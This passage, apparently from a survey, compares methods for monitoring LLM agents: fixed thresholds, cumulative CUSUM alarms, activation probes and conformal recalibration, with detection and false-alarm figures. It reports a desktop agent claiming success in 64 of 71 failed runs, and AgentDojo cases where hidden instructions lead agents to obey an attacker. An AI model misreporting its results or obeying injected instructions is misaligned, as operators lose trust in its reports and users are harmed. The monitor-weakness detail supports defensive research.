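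Tied scores may explain why the threshold was so high. The scores came from a language model that wrote its probability as text, and such models tend to repeat a few round numbers. If many successful runs share the same highest score, a threshold flags either all of them or none. The e-valuator's regression combines several scores, which spreads the runs out and allows a finer choice of limit. An ordinary threshold could gain the same advantage if it used a better score.

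The last row shows why a cutoff on a probability does not necessarily give a calibrated alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues show that this is true even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 runs each have a 99.5% chance of failing and the other 1,000 each have a 50% chance. Flagging only runs with at least a 99% chance of failing would, on average, flag 495 of the 995 successful runs. That is a false-alarm rate of about 50%, rather than the roughly 1% an operator might expect.

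The two studies also seem to disagree about speed. On one set of mathematical problems, with a 30% false-alarm target, the e-valuator needed 5.5 steps on average to detect a failed run, while every other method needed at least 6.8. The calibrated fixed threshold was faster only on AIME, a set of competition problems. The studies may disagree because they measure speed differently. If the e-valuator study's average counts an undetected failure at its full length, as run-length measures usually do, a method that catches more failures automatically looks faster. The measure in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* leaves out undetected failures.

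The quality of the scores probably matters too. In the six data sets of Sadhuka and colleagues, the average AUROC of a score ranged from only 0.59 to 0.70. Combining scores should help when each one is that weak, but when scores are strong, one reliable warning can be enough. The results on harmful output fit this pattern, because the e-valuator did better than the fixed thresholds with the general classifier but worse with the specialised one.

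### Thresholds that did not transfer

Gao's audit of activation probes checked on new test cases whether thresholds kept false-alarm rates below their targets. Gao set each threshold to do this with 95% confidence, assuming the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The table shows monitors that combine an activation probe with information from the text.

| Task | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | False alarms, 5% target | Detected, 5% target | False alarms, 10% target | Detected, 10% target |
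|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise high-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Predict refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Predict that an agent will obey an injected instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| Predict that a web agent will fail | 23 | 0.871 | – | – | – | – |

In the first two rows, the thresholds' guarantees held. Some requests in the refusal test had also appeared in training, but the guarantees still held on the 762 that had not.

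The third row comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent retrieves. Each case consists of ten attempts at the same task. The agent may obey the attacker in only some attempts, so one case can produce both a false alarm and a correct one. To set the threshold for a 10% rate, the operator took the score of the most suspicious safe attempt in each of the 100 calibration cases and used the fifth-highest.

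Of the 75 test cases with at least one safe attempt, 15 produced a false alarm. The activation probe alone had 14 false alarms, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that 14 or more would occur only 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The user's tasks differed between the two sets, while the agent and the type of attack stayed the same. A threshold can therefore fail before any drift occurs if the calibration tasks do not represent the new ones.

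A different activation probe, which averaged activations over the whole request instead of using only the last token, had the opposite problem. Its AUROC was 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting and only four at the 10% setting, with no false alarms at either. The AUROC measures how well the probe separates individual attempts, but the threshold has to exceed the score of the most suspicious of up to ten safe attempts in nearly every case.

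The number of attempts can considerably change the share of unsafe cases a monitor catches. At the 5% setting, a text-only monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases when each case had one attempt, and 2 of 38 when each had ten. An operator who calibrates on single attempts and then lets the agent retry needs a new threshold, even if the scores have not changed.

Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 unsafe cases, so he classifies it as having too little data. Even so, a monitor that catches 8% of unsafe cases would miss 38 in a row only about 4% of the time.

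The web-agent monitor had only 23 harmless calibration cases, too few to certify a threshold. A 10% target needs at least 29 cases, and a 5% target needs the 59 calculated earlier. A quantile tracker could start with fewer, but its guarantee would be too loose to be useful. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.05, its alarm rate after 23 updates is guaranteed only to be within 91 percentage points of the target.

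### A cumulative alarm for computer-use agents

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tests a cumulative alarm on an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks. It claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs, so its own reports gave the operator little warning.

The monitor combines six signals at every step, including the number of tokens, phrases such as "try again" and how unexpected the next screen is. It standardises each signal against successful runs, reverses the sign of those where a low value is suspicious, and adds them up. A CUSUM then accumulates this sum, *S*, in a running total, *W*, with a reference value of 0.5.

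Kumar and colleagues calibrated the alarm level for *W* using only successful runs. They compared *W* with a CUSUM on token counts and with a simple step limit, which raises an alarm after 74, 40 or 26 steps, depending on the target. The table gives the results for the calibrated levels.

| Permitted false-alarm rate | CURA: false alarms | CURA: failures detected | Token CUSUM: false alarms | Token CUSUM: failures detected | Step limit: false alarms | Step limit: failures detected |
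|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 2.8% | 27% | 2.8% | 18% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 6.9% | 34% | 6.9% | 34% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 15.9% | 38% | 14.5% | 47% |

These rates come from the same successful runs that set the alarm levels. In 200 random splits with separate test runs, CURA at the 10% setting had a false alarm rate of 5.6% and detected 41% of failures, so the calibration also worked on separate runs of the same agent.

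A limit of 40 steps is about the simplest fixed threshold possible. At the 10% setting, it detected 24 failures and CURA detected 30, but with so few failures the difference could be chance. CURA's lead was larger at the 20% setting, where it detected 43 failures and the step limit detected 33.

The comparison does not include a fixed threshold on *S* itself, so it cannot separate the benefit of accumulation from that of the additional signals. Accumulation alone may add little, because the token CUSUM was no better than the step limit at 10% and worse at 20%. Kumar and colleagues also tried a betting martingale, which permits checks after every step. At the 10% setting, it had a false alarm rate of 9.7% and raised its alarms earlier than the CUSUM, but it detected fewer failures.

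At the 10% setting, CURA's alarm came a median of 31 steps before the end of a failed run. That may still be too late, since a task may be impossible to save long before the agent stops. The alarm worked best on long, unproductive runs. It detected 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, 22% in the browser, and none of the five in the media player or the word processor.

False alarms also did measurable harm. At the 20% setting, an alarm brought in a stronger model to correct the agent. When Kumar and colleagues repeated 70 failed tasks with this setup, 23 succeeded. They also repeated the 46 successful tasks in which the monitor had raised a false alarm, and eight of these now failed, leaving a net gain of 15 tasks. False alarms caused at most six of the eight failures, because the other two happened without any intervention.

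When a stronger model replaced the one that planned the agent's work, the threshold's false-alarm rate tripled, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 20%. The monitor's AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.828 for the original agent. These runs appear to be repetitions of tasks the original agent had failed. Only 23 of the 69 completed repetitions succeeded, so the new false-alarm rate would be based on 23 runs of unusually hard tasks, and the new planner may not be the only cause of the increase. Kumar and colleagues conclude that operators should recalibrate the threshold on successful runs whenever the system changes in this way.

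A cumulative alarm can even be more sensitive than a single-step threshold to a change in the scores' normal level. Suppose the average *S* in successful runs rises from 0 to 1. If the six signals are independent, this rise is less than half the usual variation between steps (√6, or about 2.4), so a high single-step threshold would raise only moderately more alarms. But *W* now climbs by about 0.5 per step and reaches CURA's alarm level for the 10% setting, 16.97, after about 34 steps. Most runs longer than that will set off the alarm, whether they succeed or not.

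### Adapting after a shift

Leong's *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests adaptation more directly. On four safety classifiers, its detector caught 86.8% of the shifts that Leong constructed. Leong measured the false-alarm rate, at most 1%, on streams that reused the reference scores, so the detector may not achieve both rates at once on new traffic. Constructed shifts may also be easier to detect than the mixture of small changes in real use.

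Detecting a shift was easier than correcting for it. Conformal adaptation failed silently for three of the four classifiers. An operator who recalibrates automatically after each detected shift could therefore believe the monitor is working again when it is not. To check, the operator would need a sample of newly labelled cases after each recalibration.

Recalibration can also restore the false-alarm rate but weaken detection. Tehabsim and colleagues found that a recalibrated jailbreak detector on Llama-2 raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks than the original.

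### The comparison that is missing

A test of whether adaptation beats a fixed threshold would have to apply both to the same scores, at the same false-alarm rate, while a real system changes. None of these studies does all of this. The comparisons with the e-valuator included no drift, and Gao's thresholds were not compared with adaptive ones. CURA's alarm level stayed fixed when the planner changed. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, the robots' conditions changed, but the frozen monitor and the one that learned from outcomes both used a moving threshold, so the small gains in AUROC came from better scores.

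There is even less evidence for trend alarms, as there appears to be no published test of one on a deployed language model. The closest example, the retailer's system described by Nesen and colleagues, has no measured false-alarm rate or detection delay yet.

The made-up series of eight weekly probes shows how much the result of such a test would depend on which fixed threshold is chosen. The highest count was nine, so the threshold of ten never raised an alarm. If the normal rate is 2% and the answers are independent, that threshold produces a false alarm only once every 134 weeks on average. The table compares the CUSUM from earlier with fixed thresholds that have similar false-alarm rates.

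| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | First alarm in the series |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 9 | 50 weeks | Week 8 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 5 | 43 weeks | Week 7 |
| Fixed threshold of 11 | 395 weeks | None |
| CUSUM, alarm at 10 | 450 weeks | Week 8 |

The CUSUM is still faster, but only by a week at the higher false-alarm rate. The Mann-Kendall test is no faster than the threshold of nine. It needs all eight probes to raise its alarm, and its false-alarm rate is 3% per test, compared with 2% per week for the threshold. The test's advantage is that it works without an estimate of the normal rate. If the normal rate were 3% instead of 2%, the threshold of nine would raise a false alarm about once every seven weeks, while the Mann-Kendall test's false-alarm rate would stay roughly the same.
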